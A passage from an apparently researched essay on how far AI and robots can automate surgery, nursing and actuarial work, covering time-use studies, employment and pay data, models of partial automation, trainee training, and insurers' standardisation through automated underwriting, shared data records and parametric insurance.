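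The surgeon still put the instruments in place and pressed a key to tell the robot which of four phases the operation had reached. Another model was supposed to work out the phase from the camera images, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. So the robot could make the right movements once someone had told it the phase. Yee and colleagues blame the model's errors on the change of camera between training and the operations. If they're right, more varied training video might remove this limit.

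Yee and colleagues also tried training the model on dead tissue first, but this made almost no difference once they used all the recordings from live rabbits. They conclude that a robot needs training on live tissue to operate on it, which is a reason to doubt that the results on dead gallbladders will carry over to patients.

Press reports can make such robots sound more independent than they are. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes how humanoid robots removed the gallbladders of two live pigs. A senior surgeon controlled the robots from a console, and another surgeon or a clinical fellow helped at the operating table. The New York Sun ran the headline *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026), although it explained in the line below that surgeons had steered the robots.

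Robots may take over the work of surgeons' assistants sooner. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot controlled the camera throughout operations in live trials. It gave a better view than a human assistant, with a lower reported workload.

### What nurses spend their time on

Most of the evidence on nursing is about how nurses spend their time. In many of these studies, observers follow nurses around and time what they do, whereas the surveys of data scientists and actuaries rely on memory.

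Sumner, Chew and colleagues (2026), in *Implications for Virtual Nursing Role Development in Acute Nursing Care*, observed 48 shifts on three general wards in Singapore. Ivziku, Vollero and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Registered Nursing Time Used?*, quote a larger study of 767 nurses in the United States. These are the shares of nurses' time:

| Nurses | Records | Medication | Direct care |
|---|---|---|---|
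| United States | 35% | 17% | 19% |
| Singapore, registered nurses by day | 26% | 10% | 30%, including medication |
| Singapore, registered nurses by night | 26% | 14% | 42%, including medication |

The Singapore figures for records include both writing and reading them. In Ivziku and colleagues' own study of 13 Italian hospital units, direct care took 45% of nurses' time. Some of these differences are real, but others come from differing definitions. *Nursing Workload and Optimal Staffing in Medical and Surgical Wards* reports that estimates of direct care range from about 20% to 54%, partly because some researchers count only face-to-face contact.

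Even so, nurses in the first two countries spend a quarter to a third of their time on records, an obvious target for software. If software halved the time registered nurses in Singapore spend on records, it would save them about 110 minutes per day shift. Halving it is probably optimistic, because some of the reading is part of the nurse's judgement. In the invented hour, the nurse checked the record to find out why the patient was dizzy. Software could have flagged the new drug, but someone had to notice the dizziness first.

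The physical work looks much harder to automate. Enrolled nurses in Singapore, who do more of the washing, feeding and toileting than registered nurses, spent an average of 57 minutes per day shift and 103 minutes per night shift helping patients use the toilet or changing them. A robot would have to do this in a small bathroom while supporting the weight of a frail person who might fall or resist.

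Nurses also do several things at once. Registered nurses in Singapore were multitasking for 209 minutes of an 11½-hour day shift, or about 30% of it. In *Exploring nurses' multitasking in clinical settings using a multimethod study*, nurses were also doing something else during 58% of the time they spent on scheduled medication. A machine that took over one activity might save less time than nurses spend on it, because they are also watching or talking to the patient.

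Hospital robots have so far taken on simpler work. Juan (2022) describes Moxi, a robot that carries medicines and supplies in some hospitals. The time studies suggest that it could save nurses little time. In the multitasking study, looking for supplies and equipment took 0.3% of nurses' time. In Singapore, collecting and sending laboratory samples took registered nurses about 9 minutes of a day shift, and a robot could do only the sending. A robot might save more time by fetching medicines, and errands could take nurses much longer in a hospital with a worse layout.

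The hospital in Singapore is developing "virtual nurses", qualified people who could monitor patients, organise discharges and teach families remotely. This isn't automation, but work that a nurse can do entirely through a screen involves no hands-on care, which removes one of the main obstacles to giving it to an AI system later.

### Estimates for whole occupations

If nursing were clearly harder to automate than surgery, we might expect estimates of automation risk to be lower for nurses than for surgeons. The best-known estimates are by the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, who circulated them in 2013 and published them in a journal in 2017. They had experts judge whether each of a small set of occupations could be computerised, then used a statistical model to extend these judgements to hundreds of other occupations based on the skills each one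 needs.

"The Future of Employment" gives physicians and surgeons a 0.4% probability of computerisation and registered nurses 0.9%. Taken literally, these figures contradict the observation that nursing is harder to automate than surgery, but both are so close to zero that the difference means very little. The paper's table also doesn't separate surgeons from other doctors.

Spearing and Gutacker reproduce more revealing figures from the same table: 2% for practitioners who diagnose and treat patients, 39% for home health aides, and 91% for medical records technicians. The figure for records technicians fits the evidence on nurses' paperwork. The 39% is harder to believe, because home health aides do much the same physical care as Singapore's enrolled nurses, in homes that aren't set up for robots. Frey and Osborne's model may have treated work that needs little formal education as easy to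 automate, which Moravec's paradox suggests is a mistake.

Later estimates don't settle whether nursing is harder to automate than surgery. The UK's Office for National Statistics estimated in 2019 that 25% of health professionals' jobs and 35% of health associate professionals' jobs were at risk, but these groups are too broad to compare surgeons with nurses. Spearing and Gutacker also looked at American workers' ratings of how automated their own occupations were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.0 in health care and 2.1 elsewhere, so health care as a whole doesn't seem unusually resistant to automation.

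### What machines can't do and what patients want

A hospital might keep people in a job because machines can't do it or because patients prefer people. Juan argues that robots will replace nurses if nursing is only a series of tasks, and asks whether it is. Sumner and colleagues think it isn't, and describe the nurse's presence and relationship with the patient as central to healing.

Westbrook, Duffield and colleagues (2011) write in *How much time do nurses have for patients?* that nurses' time with patients is associated with better outcomes and fewer errors. The association alone doesn't show why. Nurses who spend longer with patients may notice more problems, and sensors could do some of that monitoring. But if patients recover better because they have company, a machine would be a poor substitute, at least for people who know it's a machine.

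One way to separate what machines can do from what patients prefer is to imagine a machine that does a task as well as a good nurse. Few patients would care whether a nurse or the machine updated their records. Many would probably still want a person to tell them about a bad scan. Patients might prefer either for help with the toilet, because some might find a machine less embarrassing than a stranger.

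Preference seems to matter less during an operation, because the patient is usually unconscious, but it still matters beforehand, when the patient decides whom to trust. Armitage notes that patients have limited trust in clinical decisions made without a doctor, but expects that trust to grow as people get used to AI systems that know them well. Patients already let a laser reshape their eyes under a surgeon's supervision, so at least some will accept a machine once it has a good record.

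### How far the comparison applies to actuaries

The patient's dizziness and the invented insurer's £156 million of payments both looked routine, but the dizziness turned out to be a sign of a new drug, and the payments perhaps of a new payment process. Nobody had told the nurse or the actuary what the real problem was, so they had to notice that something was odd and know whom to ask.

The surgical robots did best after people had prepared the problem, by exposing two separate tubes or approving a plan for the bone. Similarly, AI models do best on actuarial exam questions, which are already framed. In both fields, a high success rate on prepared problems is weak evidence of how well a machine would do the preparation.

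Most of what makes nursing look safe from automation doesn't apply to actuarial work. Actuaries don't lift patients, and few policyholders care whether a person or a machine calculated the reserve. Actuaries work almost entirely through files, software and conversation, all of which AI agents can already use to some extent. Automating their work would therefore require only better AI models, while automating nursing would also require better robots.

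## What happens to jobs when only part of the work is automated?

If AI did all of an actuary's calculation and most of the data preparation, a study that used to take 100 hours might still take 62. An insurer could then employ fewer actuaries or ask for more studies. When machines took over actuarial arithmetic in the twentieth century, insurers asked for more studies, and demand for actuaries kept rising. That could happen again. But trainees do much of the work AI is taking over, so they could lose most of their tasks even if the total number of actuaries doesn't fall.

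### Saving 38 hours in 100

The shares in this example are invented, partly because nobody seems to have measured how much time actuaries spend on framing:

| Stage | Hours now | Calculation is free | Data preparation also falls by four fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Preparing the data | 35 | 35 | 7 |
| Choosing the model | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Calculating | 10 | 0 | 0 |
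| Explaining and signing | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 62 |

Instant calculation would save only 10 hours. Once the data work shrinks too, better tools for data work and calculation can save at most another 7 hours. Framing still takes 25 hours, but that is now 40% of the study instead of 25%. If AI did everything else perfectly and instantly, each study would still take 25 hours, so an actuary could do at most four times as many as before. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

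A department of 100 actuaries now needs only 62 people to do the same studies as before. The insurer would have to request 61% more studies to keep all 100 busy (100 ÷ 62 = 1.61). If a regulator requires one reserve opinion a year, the insurer won't buy a second just because it is cheaper. But it might want reserve estimates every month instead of every quarter, or separate prices for delivery vans.

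### When one weak stage spoils the study

The table treats each stage as independent, but in a reserve study, perfect data can't make up for asking the wrong question. The economist Michael Kremer described this kind of dependence in a 1993 model named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, explains that in this model the whole production process fails if any step fails. Improving some steps therefore tends to make the others more valuable.

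Suppose we score each of the five stages from 0 to 1 and multiply the scores to get the quality of the study. If every stage scores 0.9, the study scores 0.59. Perfecting the framing would add about 0.07 to the study's score, compared with 0.10 if the other four stages were already perfect.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this model to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. In the invented study, a machine might score 0.8 on data preparation, compared with the actuary's 0.9. If nothing else changed, the study's quality would fall from 0.59 to 0.52. But if the actuary used the extra time to raise the other four stages to 0.95, quality would rise to 0.65. So it can be worth automating a task even when the machine does it worse than the person.

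Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income because it makes the remaining tasks more valuable. They also think that when tasks depend on one another, the usual measures of exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task separately, overstate how many people will lose their jobs.

This gives more reason for optimism about actuaries' pay than about how many of them are employed. The quality gain in the example depends on the actuary keeping the saved hours. If an insurer instead cuts its staff by 38% to lower costs, the study will be worse than before. Some insurers may accept that, especially if they can't easily tell a study that scores 0.52 from one that scores 0.65.

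Interdependence between steps can also cause people to lose work to AI. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) study jobs made up of sequential steps, where AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a "chain". In their model, a firm may give AI a step that people do better because it lies between steps that AI already does. They find that, in practice, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones.

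People can lose a task to a machine even when they do it better. In the actuary's study, choosing the model comes between preparing the data and calculating. An insurer might let AI choose the model too, if stopping for an actuary costs more than a slightly worse choice. That would cut the study to 47 hours.

### Which part of the job the machine takes

Automating the same amount of work in two jobs can have opposite results. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks in the United States. Computers took over a lot of routine work in both jobs, such as recording transactions or compiling inventories. Accounting clerks mostly lost the easier part of their job and were left with problems that required specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost the harder part and were left with counting, weighing and stocking shelves.

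| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% while their number fell by 31%. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13%, but their number almost tripled. Both pay figures are adjusted for inflation.

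Autor and Thompson's explanation is that one worker has to do all the tasks that remain in a job. If those tasks are harder on average, fewer people qualify and each can earn more. If they are easier, more people can do the job, and competition between them lowers pay. Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations, measuring the expertise a task needs by how rare the words in its description are. Where machines had removed the less expert tasks, pay rose and employment fell relative to other occupations. The reverse happened where machines had removed the expert tasks.

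The changes in the number of jobs could have other explanations. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks may have become so productive that employers needed fewer of them, regardless of how many people were qualified. The growth of large warehouses presumably also added jobs for inventory clerks.

For actuaries, calculation and much of the data preparation seem to be the less expert part of the job. Automating these tasks should raise the expertise the job requires, and probably the pay. But AI is also getting better at choosing models, and already does well on the exams that keep most people out of the profession. If it took over the technical judgement and left people to collect files and present results, actuaries could end up more like the inventory clerks. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson warn that automating expert tasks can raise productivity and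 still lower pay, because more people become qualified to do the work. Actuarial exams and licences might delay this by keeping newcomers out even after the work became easier.

### From logarithm tables to spreadsheets

Actuarial work has already gone through one long period of automation. *Calculating Devices and Actuarial Work* (Lewin, Evans and colleagues, 1989) traces it using published records and interviews with actuaries whose memories went back to about 1930.

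The earliest calculating aids were printed tables. Logarithms, published in 1614, turned multiplication into addition. In the early nineteenth century, actuaries added tables of running totals, which let them replace a long sum with one subtraction. In 1865 one enthusiast for the arithmometer, a mechanical calculator, was convinced that the "days of hand work in the actuary's craft" were ending, but they lasted about another century. In 1877 the Prudential, a British insurer, needed six months to review its 2.5 million policies, with 300 clerks sharing 24 arithmometers, according to History of Information's *The Prudential Employs 300 Clerks Reviewing 2,500,000 Insurance Policies*. Lewin and colleagues saw valuations from around 1900 that actuaries had still done entirely with logarithms.

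Punched cards, which store each record as a pattern of holes, made sorting much faster. Twenty-five American actuaries watched a demonstration of a punched-card machine in 1890, according to *Co-evolution of Information Processing Technology and Use*. For an American study of death rates that began in 1901, the organisers expected one machine to sort three million cards within four months. But mechanising the sorting created a large data preparation job, because someone had to punch the cards first. At the expected rate of 4,000 to 5,000 cards a day, that would take one clerk 600 to 750 working days.

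British insurers began using computers in the late 1950s, and most had them by the end of the 1960s. At first, actuaries mainly used them to speed up existing methods. Desktop computers and spreadsheets followed in the 1980s. By 1989, according to Lewin and colleagues, a large part of the calculation that students and junior actuaries used to do had "simply disappeared", yet demand for actuaries was still "increasing relentlessly".

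Insurers used much of the new capacity for work that had been too expensive before. According to The Actuary Magazine's *Calculation Tools Used Way Back When* (2019), American actuaries in 1949 rarely projected the finances of an insurer or pension plan, because even one set of assumptions took so much calculation. By the 1980s, some British insurers had computer models of their whole business and could test, for example, what would happen if AIDS raised death rates. They also sold policies that would have been impractical to administer by hand.

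The clerks who did the calculating had less to gain from automation than actuaries did. Before computers, some insurers employed pools of women to operate calculating machines called comptometers. Computers took over the task that defined these clerks' job, whereas actuaries kept several other tasks. Counts of these clerks over time are hard to find, and the national figures for accounting clerks are a rough guide at best, since those clerks also kept other tasks.

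This history shows that a profession can grow while machines take over its most visible task. Mechanical calculation didn't necessarily cause the growth, because insurance and pensions were expanding anyway. The history is also a limited guide to AI, which can already help with every stage of the work, while the arithmometer could only calculate.

### How many actuaries there are now

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 33,600 actuaries in 2024, 55% more than the 21,700 in 2010. The count rose 11% from 2023 to 2024, which is surprisingly large and may be partly noise. The trend is more reliable than the exact number, because a separate Bureau survey found only 25,470 actuaries in May 2023, compared with 30,200 for that year in the main series.

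Actuaries' pay rose too, but no faster than other workers' pay. Their median pay was $87,650 in 2010, about 2.6 times the median for all workers, and $125,770 in 2024, about 2.5 times. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts higher relative pay and slower job growth when software removes the less expert tasks, but neither happened to actuaries over this period. Rising demand for actuaries may have hidden the effect, or software may not have changed the job much in those years.

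Past forecasts of actuarial employment were fairly accurate. In its 2012–13 handbook, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 27,500 actuaries by 2020. The number was slightly behind schedule in 2018, at 25,000 according to a later edition, but had passed the projection by 2023. The Bureau now expects 40,900 by 2034, an increase of 22%, compared with 3% for all occupations. Its *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) lists actuaries among the jobs expected to grow with the use of information technology, but projects a 5.1% fall in employment of claims adjusters, examiners and investigators.

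These projections are weak evidence about what AI will do, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace (*Employment Projections*, 2026). If technology advances much faster, the Bureau thinks its method is unlikely to give reasonable results. Recent AI results in mathematics are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

Estimates of exposure to automation don't settle what will happen to jobs either. Frey and Osborne's 2013 study gave actuaries a 21% probability of computerisation, according to the website AI Job Watch. The number of actuaries then grew by about half. That growth doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since an event with a 21% probability usually doesn't happen, and an occupation can change a great deal without losing workers. The same website scores actuaries' exposure to generative AI at 88 out of 100.

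A job with a high exposure score can still leave a lot of work for people to do. Some of the studies behind these scores count a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. A job in which AI exactly halved the time for every task would count as fully exposed, but half the hours would remain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, introduced in August 2026, combine five such sources. The Bureau warns that the categories don't forecast job losses, and that all five sources leave out bottlenecks and the ways tasks depend on one another. Gans and Goldfarb's objection therefore applies directly to the categories. The categories may also understate exposure, because the three sources that estimate what AI could do assume abilities from mid-2023 or earlier.

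### Hiring in exposed jobs

Employment has started to fall in some jobs that AI could plausibly do. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) covers 18 occupations that the Bureau had flagged as exposed, which account for about 10 million jobs. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while overall employment rose by 0.8%. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with health care, it fell by 1.6% for the second year running, according to the Daily Herald's version of the story. The number of customer service representatives fell by 4.8%, or about 130,000.

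Removing the one fast-growing job makes the fall look worse, though the reason for removing it is sensible. Companies may also have moved call centres abroad or cut staff for reasons unrelated to AI. The more important limitation is that these figures end in May 2025, well before the current models came out.

Goldman Sachs economists, quoted in the same story, looked at job openings instead. They found that openings had fallen below their pre-pandemic level in occupations where AI could replace people, and had fallen more gradually where AI mainly assists people or has little to do with the work. If this difference is due to AI, employers may be responding first by not filling vacancies, which would hurt people entering a profession more than those already in it.

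The actuarial job market seems healthier. DW Simpson's *2026 Market Trends in Actuarial Recruiting* (2026) puts unemployment among actuaries below 1% throughout 2025, although DW Simpson is a recruiter and has an interest in making the market look strong. In November 2026, the consultancy WTW reported that fewer actuaries were leaving their employers and that employers increasingly valued AI and programming skills, according to Actuarial Post's *Beyond the exam*. Lower turnover could mean actuaries are content, or that they see fewer jobs to move to.

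Employers still advertise for junior actuaries. Arizona State University's career page for actuaries shows 2,347 recent US postings for actuarial analysts, usually a junior title, and 1,198 for actuaries. The page doesn't give figures for earlier years, so postings may have fallen or risen.

### Where trainees would learn judgement

The 38 hours saved in the invented study would come from some staff more than others. Suppose trainees do all the data preparation and calculation, and senior actuaries do the rest. Automation cuts the trainees' time on each study from 45 hours to 7, while the seniors still work 55. Total hours fall by 38%, but the trainees' hours fall by 84%.

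Greater demand for studies wouldn't fully solve this. If the insurer wanted 61% more studies, it would still need 100 people, but about 89 would be senior actuaries and 11 trainees, instead of 55 and 45. It would need many more senior actuaries but would be training far fewer people for that role.

The worry that automation will deprive trainees of practice is old. In the 1930s, a recruit to a British life insurer usually began by calculating surrender values, the amounts paid to customers who cancel their policies. After a couple of years, the recruit might move on to claims and eventually to valuation, learning the principles along the way. When computers took over that work, Lewin and colleagues asked how students would now acquire their skills. The profession evidently found an answer, since it kept producing actuaries for the next 37 years. Part of the answer was probably compiling data,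 which is still how trainees often start, but AI is now taking over that work too.

Routine work may not have taught as much as people assume. In *Actuarial work in the mid-1970s*, Balson recalls pricing pension schemes by adding up salaries and applying a factor, which he calls "mindless drudgery". The lesson that stayed with him came from a senior actuary. A colleague had plotted a few withdrawal rates, the rates at which people leave a scheme, and hoped to spend the afternoon fitting a new mathematical curve to them. The actuary drew a line through the points by hand and told him to use that. Balson took years to realise that the lesson was about materiality, meaning how much precision a decision needs. But some routine work did train people. Converting policies from one type to another, for example, was a junior task that required actuarial understanding.

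A trainee could learn from a senior's corrections without doing the drudgery, perhaps by reviewing an AI system's work with the senior. Ingram and Yeung think AI probably needs more supervision than a new trainee, partly because it often doesn't retain corrections from one day to the next. If so, the trainee will have plenty of mistakes to learn from. But spotting a mistake that looks plausible takes judgement the trainee doesn't have yet.

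Insurers also have to pay for training, but they currently get useful work from trainees while they learn. If a machine does that work for almost nothing, training becomes only an expense, and the trained actuary can leave for a competitor that paid none of it. Each insurer may then prefer to hire experienced people and leave the training to others. Davis raises the same concern about training, at a time when many American insurance staff are about to retire.

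### Whether checking cancels the savings

The 62-hour study allows only 7 hours for the actuary to attend to the AI's data work. Suppose the actuary spends those hours checking it, and has to redo all 35 hours of work whenever the check finds a serious error. If that happens in a fifth of studies, data preparation takes 7 + 0.2 × 35 = 14 hours on average, and the whole study takes 69 hours. The saving on data preparation disappears only if four studies in five fail the check. So the AI saves time on this stage unless checking is very slow or the AI is very unreliable.

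In 1949, actuaries often accepted roughly double the arithmetic so that each number could be recalculated independently. For the British mortality tables published in 1934, machines also did every multiplication twice. The machines were still worthwhile because they were so much faster than working by hand.

A second AI system could repeat the work cheaply, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Some early users of calculating machines had a similar concern and recommended checking one machine's results on another, preferably from a different maker. With AI, even using a different maker's system might not be enough. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index was much more lenient than the human judges.

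Checking takes longest where the work depends on framing. An actuary can compare AI's data with the insurer's accounts fairly quickly. It is harder to tell from a finished reserve study whether the AI should have asked the claims department about payment speeds. Suppose AI drafts the entire study, but the actuary still has to think through the framing (25 hours), check the data (7), review the choice of model (5), and explain and sign the result (15). That comes to 52 hours, only 10 fewer than when AI did just the data preparation and calculation. The review could be much shorter if the AI recorded whom it asked and what they answered.

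This fits Natoli's view that the bottleneck is now trust. It also means the number of studies may be a misleading measure of productivity. If an actuary receives ten times as many drafts but can properly check only twice as many as before, they can at most double their output without lowering their standards.

### What a required signature protects

Some actuarial work legally requires a qualified person. The federal licence for US pension actuaries requires exams and experience. According to the careers website New Bearings, an actuary must also personally attest to opinions on insurers' reserves and the certification of proposed insurance rates.

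These rules require a signature, but they don't protect the jobs of everyone who used to prepare the work behind it. A country could keep its signature requirement and still lose most of its actuaries. An actuary who works 1,700 hours a year can complete 17 studies at 100 hours each, or 27 at 62 hours. If the law required only the 15 hours of explaining and signing, the same person could complete 113.

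Liability probably protects more of the work from automation. After Mercer's $500 million settlement with Alaska, a consulting firm has good reason not to let its actuaries sign 113 valuations a year that they have barely read. How much checking a firm will pay for depends on the likely cost of a mistake, and on whether its insurers and the courts accept AI's work as a reasonable basis for an opinion. If AI made fewer errors than junior staff, a cautious firm might eventually want less human involvement.

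Actuaries have signed off on work outside their control before. In the 1960s, separate computer departments took over insurers' policy records. Some actuaries felt they had lost control of the valuation data while remaining responsible for certifying it, but insurers kept the arrangement.

Under the experience requirement, someone who wants to become a licensed pension actuary has to spend time doing pension work, and an insurer or consulting firm has to employ them while they do it. If firms stop hiring trainees because machines prepare the valuations, there will eventually be too few people allowed to sign them.

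## Can firms reorganise the work so that machines can do it?

The tests of AI systems mostly measure how well a machine handles messy work as it stands, but a firm can also make the work less messy. This is probably the best objection to the claim that the need to frame problems and prepare data protects professional jobs. Insurers have been reorganising work in this way for years. It works well for common cases but has spread less than one might expect. Among US life insurers surveyed in 2025, only about 12% of applications qualified for a decision with no human involvement.

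### Roads for cars and shelves for robots

In his 2014 paper on Polanyi's paradox, Autor used the term "environmental control" for reorganising work so that machines can do it. Robots in car factories fit windscreens to new cars, but when a windscreen breaks, a technician replaces it. The robot can do its job because the factory presents every car to it in the same way, while the technician has to remove the broken glass and prepare whatever frame is left. Cars also depend on environmental control. They can barely drive off smooth surfaces, so people paved much of the landscape for them.

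Autor's most detailed example is a warehouse robot made by Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012. At the time, no affordable robot could pick thousands of different products off shelves. Kiva's engineers avoided the problem by having robots carry whole shelves to human workers, who did the picking. The robots only had to move identical racks across a flat floor. An operating theatre similarly gives a surgical robot a controlled setting.

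Firms might make professional work easier for machines to do by using forms with fixed questions, a shared format for records, or contracts that leave little to interpret, all of which insurers have tried.

### Life insurance from fixed questions

Underwriting means deciding whether to insure someone and at what price. Traditionally, an applicant for life insurance has a medical examination and gives blood or urine samples. An underwriter then reads the results and decides what else to ask, which is a small piece of framing. Automatic underwriting replaces this with roughly four steps:

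1. The insurer checks whether the product, the amount of cover and the applicant's age qualify for a faster route.
2. The applicant answers fixed questions about health and habits.
3. Software collects records, such as past prescriptions and driving offences.
4. Rules or a statistical model turn all this into a decision, or pass the application to an underwriter.

Most US life insurers now use at least some of these steps. According to Gen Re's *From AU to Next Gen*, 82% of the insurers in the reinsurer's 2024 survey had at least partly introduced a route that lets some applicants skip the examination. But an underwriter usually still has a role. Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025), which covers 30 insurers, divides the applications they processed in 2024 like this:

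| Route | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Eligible for a fully automated decision | 12% |
| Eligible to skip the examination, but with an underwriter's review | 47% |
| Traditional underwriting | 41% |

The combined share of the two faster routes grew from 42% in the 2021 survey to 59% in 2025. The median decision took 7 days on the faster routes and 22 days on the traditional one, though the faster routes get the simpler cases.

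British figures are much higher. Mortgage Soup's *UnderwriteMe reports 90% instant acceptance for mental health life cover disclosures* cites the underwriting platform UnderwriteMe's own data for 2024, in which 85% of life insurance applications and 80% of critical illness applications needed no manual work. The Society of Actuaries' *A Decade into Accelerated Underwriting* points out that insurers don't agree on what counts as automatic, and one platform may not represent a country. Still, definitions probably don't explain the whole gap between the American 12% and the British 85%. If they don't, the American figure partly reflects how US insurers have chosen to organise the work, and it could rise a lot without better AI.

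Insurers expect more deaths among customers who skip the examination than among those who take it, and they call the difference mortality slippage. Slippage of 10% means 110 expected deaths among customers who skipped the examination for every 100 among the same number of fully examined customers. About two thirds of the insurers that gave Gen Re an estimate put it between 6% and 15%. To track slippage, 59% of insurers use random holdouts, which means they still examine a random selection of the applicants who could have skipped the examination.

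Fixed questions suit healthy people best. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Market study into the distribution of pure protection products to retail customers* (2026) found that people with complex medical needs have less choice of life, critical illness and income protection insurance. Getting their medical records can be slow and costly. Among policyholders with a medical condition, 52% had to compromise on their cover because of its price, compared with 14% of other policyholders. This is mainly because people with illnesses generally cost more to insure. But firms also told the FCA that the standard formats of the online portals advisers use can discourage insurers from developing products that don't fit them, so standardisation can simplify a market by excluding unusual cases.

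### One record for many insurers

Lloyd's of London is a market where brokers arrange cover for large or unusual risks, often with several insurers sharing one contract. Firms have traditionally typed details of the same contract into their systems more than once. Lloyd's planned to end this with the Core Data Record, a standard set of fields that the broker and insurers would complete as part of agreeing each contract. A central service would then check and store the record, as Lloyd's explained in 2023, and the premium and claims systems would use the stored version. Lloyd's promised in its *Blueprint Two Foundational Playbook for Brokers* (2022) that firms would capture the data only once and that machines could fully interpret the contracts.

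This has gone slowly. The Core Data Record was part of Blueprint Two, a larger programme that was supposed to make the market fully digital by the second quarter of 2024. The deadline slipped to some time before 2028, and then Lloyd's shelved the programme, according to City AM's *Lloyd’s of London quietly shelves Blueprint Two to rethink strategy*. The data standards have survived, and Chris Jones, who heads a trade body for London insurers, told Reinsurance News that they were among the programme's successes. But in December 2025 the Lloyd’s Market Association (2025) still listed adoption of the record among its aims for the coming year. Nobody seems to have published the share of contracts that use it, or how many still need retyping.

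One difficulty is that the record has to fit every kind of contract. Until this year it had no fields designed for treaty reinsurance, in which one insurer covers a whole set of another's policies instead of a single risk. The London Market Group, which represents firms in the market, added them in May after a consultation involving 68 organisations, according to its *Data Council Launches Core Data Record v3.3, Supporting Treaty Reinsurance* (2026). People in different departments of one insurer can mean three different things by "reserves", so it isn't surprising that agreeing on a common vocabulary for a whole market takes years.

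The incentive may also have been weak. Lloyd's made a profit of £10.6 billion in 2025, according to Skadden's *Lloyd’s of London* (2026), so untidy data evidently didn't stop the market from making money.

Lloyd's own reason, given in *Blueprint Two*, is that the technology used by firms in the market has "advanced markedly" since Lloyd's conceived the programme, though it doesn't specify which technology. If this includes AI that can read an ordinary contract and fill in the fields, some of the standardising may no longer be worth doing. Better machines reduce the need to control the environment they work in, just as a car that could cross fields would need fewer roads.

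### Paying for a measurement instead of a loss

After a storm, an ordinary insurer sends a loss adjuster to estimate the damage. Parametric insurance skips this step. *Uncertain waters* (Garcia Ocampo and Lopez Moreira, 2024), a paper by staff of two international bodies for financial regulation, describes its three parts. The index is a measurement, such as wind speed, from an independent source. The trigger is the level the index must reach for the insurer to pay, and the payout structure determines how much it pays.

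In an invented example, a factory owner buys a policy that pays £10 million if the wind at one weather station reaches 120 km/h. A storm measured at 118 km/h causes £8 million of damage, and the policy pays nothing. The station worked properly and the insurer kept to the contract. A loss adjuster would have seen the damage, but the payout depends only on the measured wind speed.

The possible mismatch between payout and loss is called basis risk. It is the cost of replacing a judgement with a formula, and it runs in both directions. The table compares the owner's policy with a second one that starts paying at 100 km/h and rises evenly to £10 million at 120:

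| Wind at the station | Damage | All-or-nothing policy pays | Sliding policy pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 km/h | £8 million | £0 | £9 million |
| 121 km/h | £3 million | £10 million | £10 million |
| 95 km/h, with stronger wind at the factory | £8 million | £0 | £0 |

The sliding policy does much better in the first storm, although it would cost more because it pays more often. It doesn't help in the third, where the station is in the wrong place, but a wind gauge on the factory roof might. Some flood insurers already put sensors on the insured building to measure water depth, according to Garcia Ocampo and Lopez Moreira.

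In 2024 the World Bank issued a catastrophe bond that would pay Jamaica up to $150 million of investors' money if a hurricane's air pressure and path met set conditions. Hurricane Beryl struck that year, and the prime minister declared the island a disaster area. But the air pressure narrowly missed the trigger, so the bond paid nothing (Insurance Journal, *Jamaica Catastrophe Bond Headed for Full Payout After Hurricane, World Bank Says*, 2025). A separate parametric policy did pay Jamaica $26.6 million after Beryl, according to Reinsurance News.

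When Hurricane Melissa hit in October 2025, the bond paid in full. The firm that calculated the payout confirmed it nine days after landfall, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), which is very fast for a disaster on this scale. In May 2026, Jamaica replaced the bond with a $200 million one that divides the area into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold. It pays 30% when a storm just crosses a threshold and up to 100% for stronger storms. A storm that falls just short of a threshold could therefore still cost Jamaica a $60 million payout.

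Other failures look more like misframing. Garcia Ocampo and Lopez Moreira describe an insurance policy for Bali's tourism industry that would pay out after a volcanic eruption, depending partly on how much ash fell. When a volcano erupted in 2018, too little ash fell to trigger a payment, but tourists cancelled their trips and businesses closed. The policy relied on an accurate measure of ash, but ashfall was a poor guide to how much the businesses could lose.

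Parametric insurance is still a small part of the market. Garcia Ocampo and Lopez Moreira quote industry estimates of $14.8 billion to $18 billion in premiums for 2023, or about 0.8% of property and accident insurance worldwide. Most of the supervisors they surveyed had no figures, and where figures existed, the share was below 1%. Garcia Ocampo and Lopez Moreira list basis risk, complexity and regulation among the main obstacles. Insurers have withdrawn some products for households and small businesses because customers didn't think they were worth the money. Daniel Mercer's *Parametric insurance* (2026), a study of 362 small and medium-sized Italian firms, likewise reports that a central concern was suffering serious losses without receiving a payment.

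Few payouts should need a loss adjuster, but the process still involves people. US regulators require customers to show that they suffered some loss, although they have accepted even a text message as proof.

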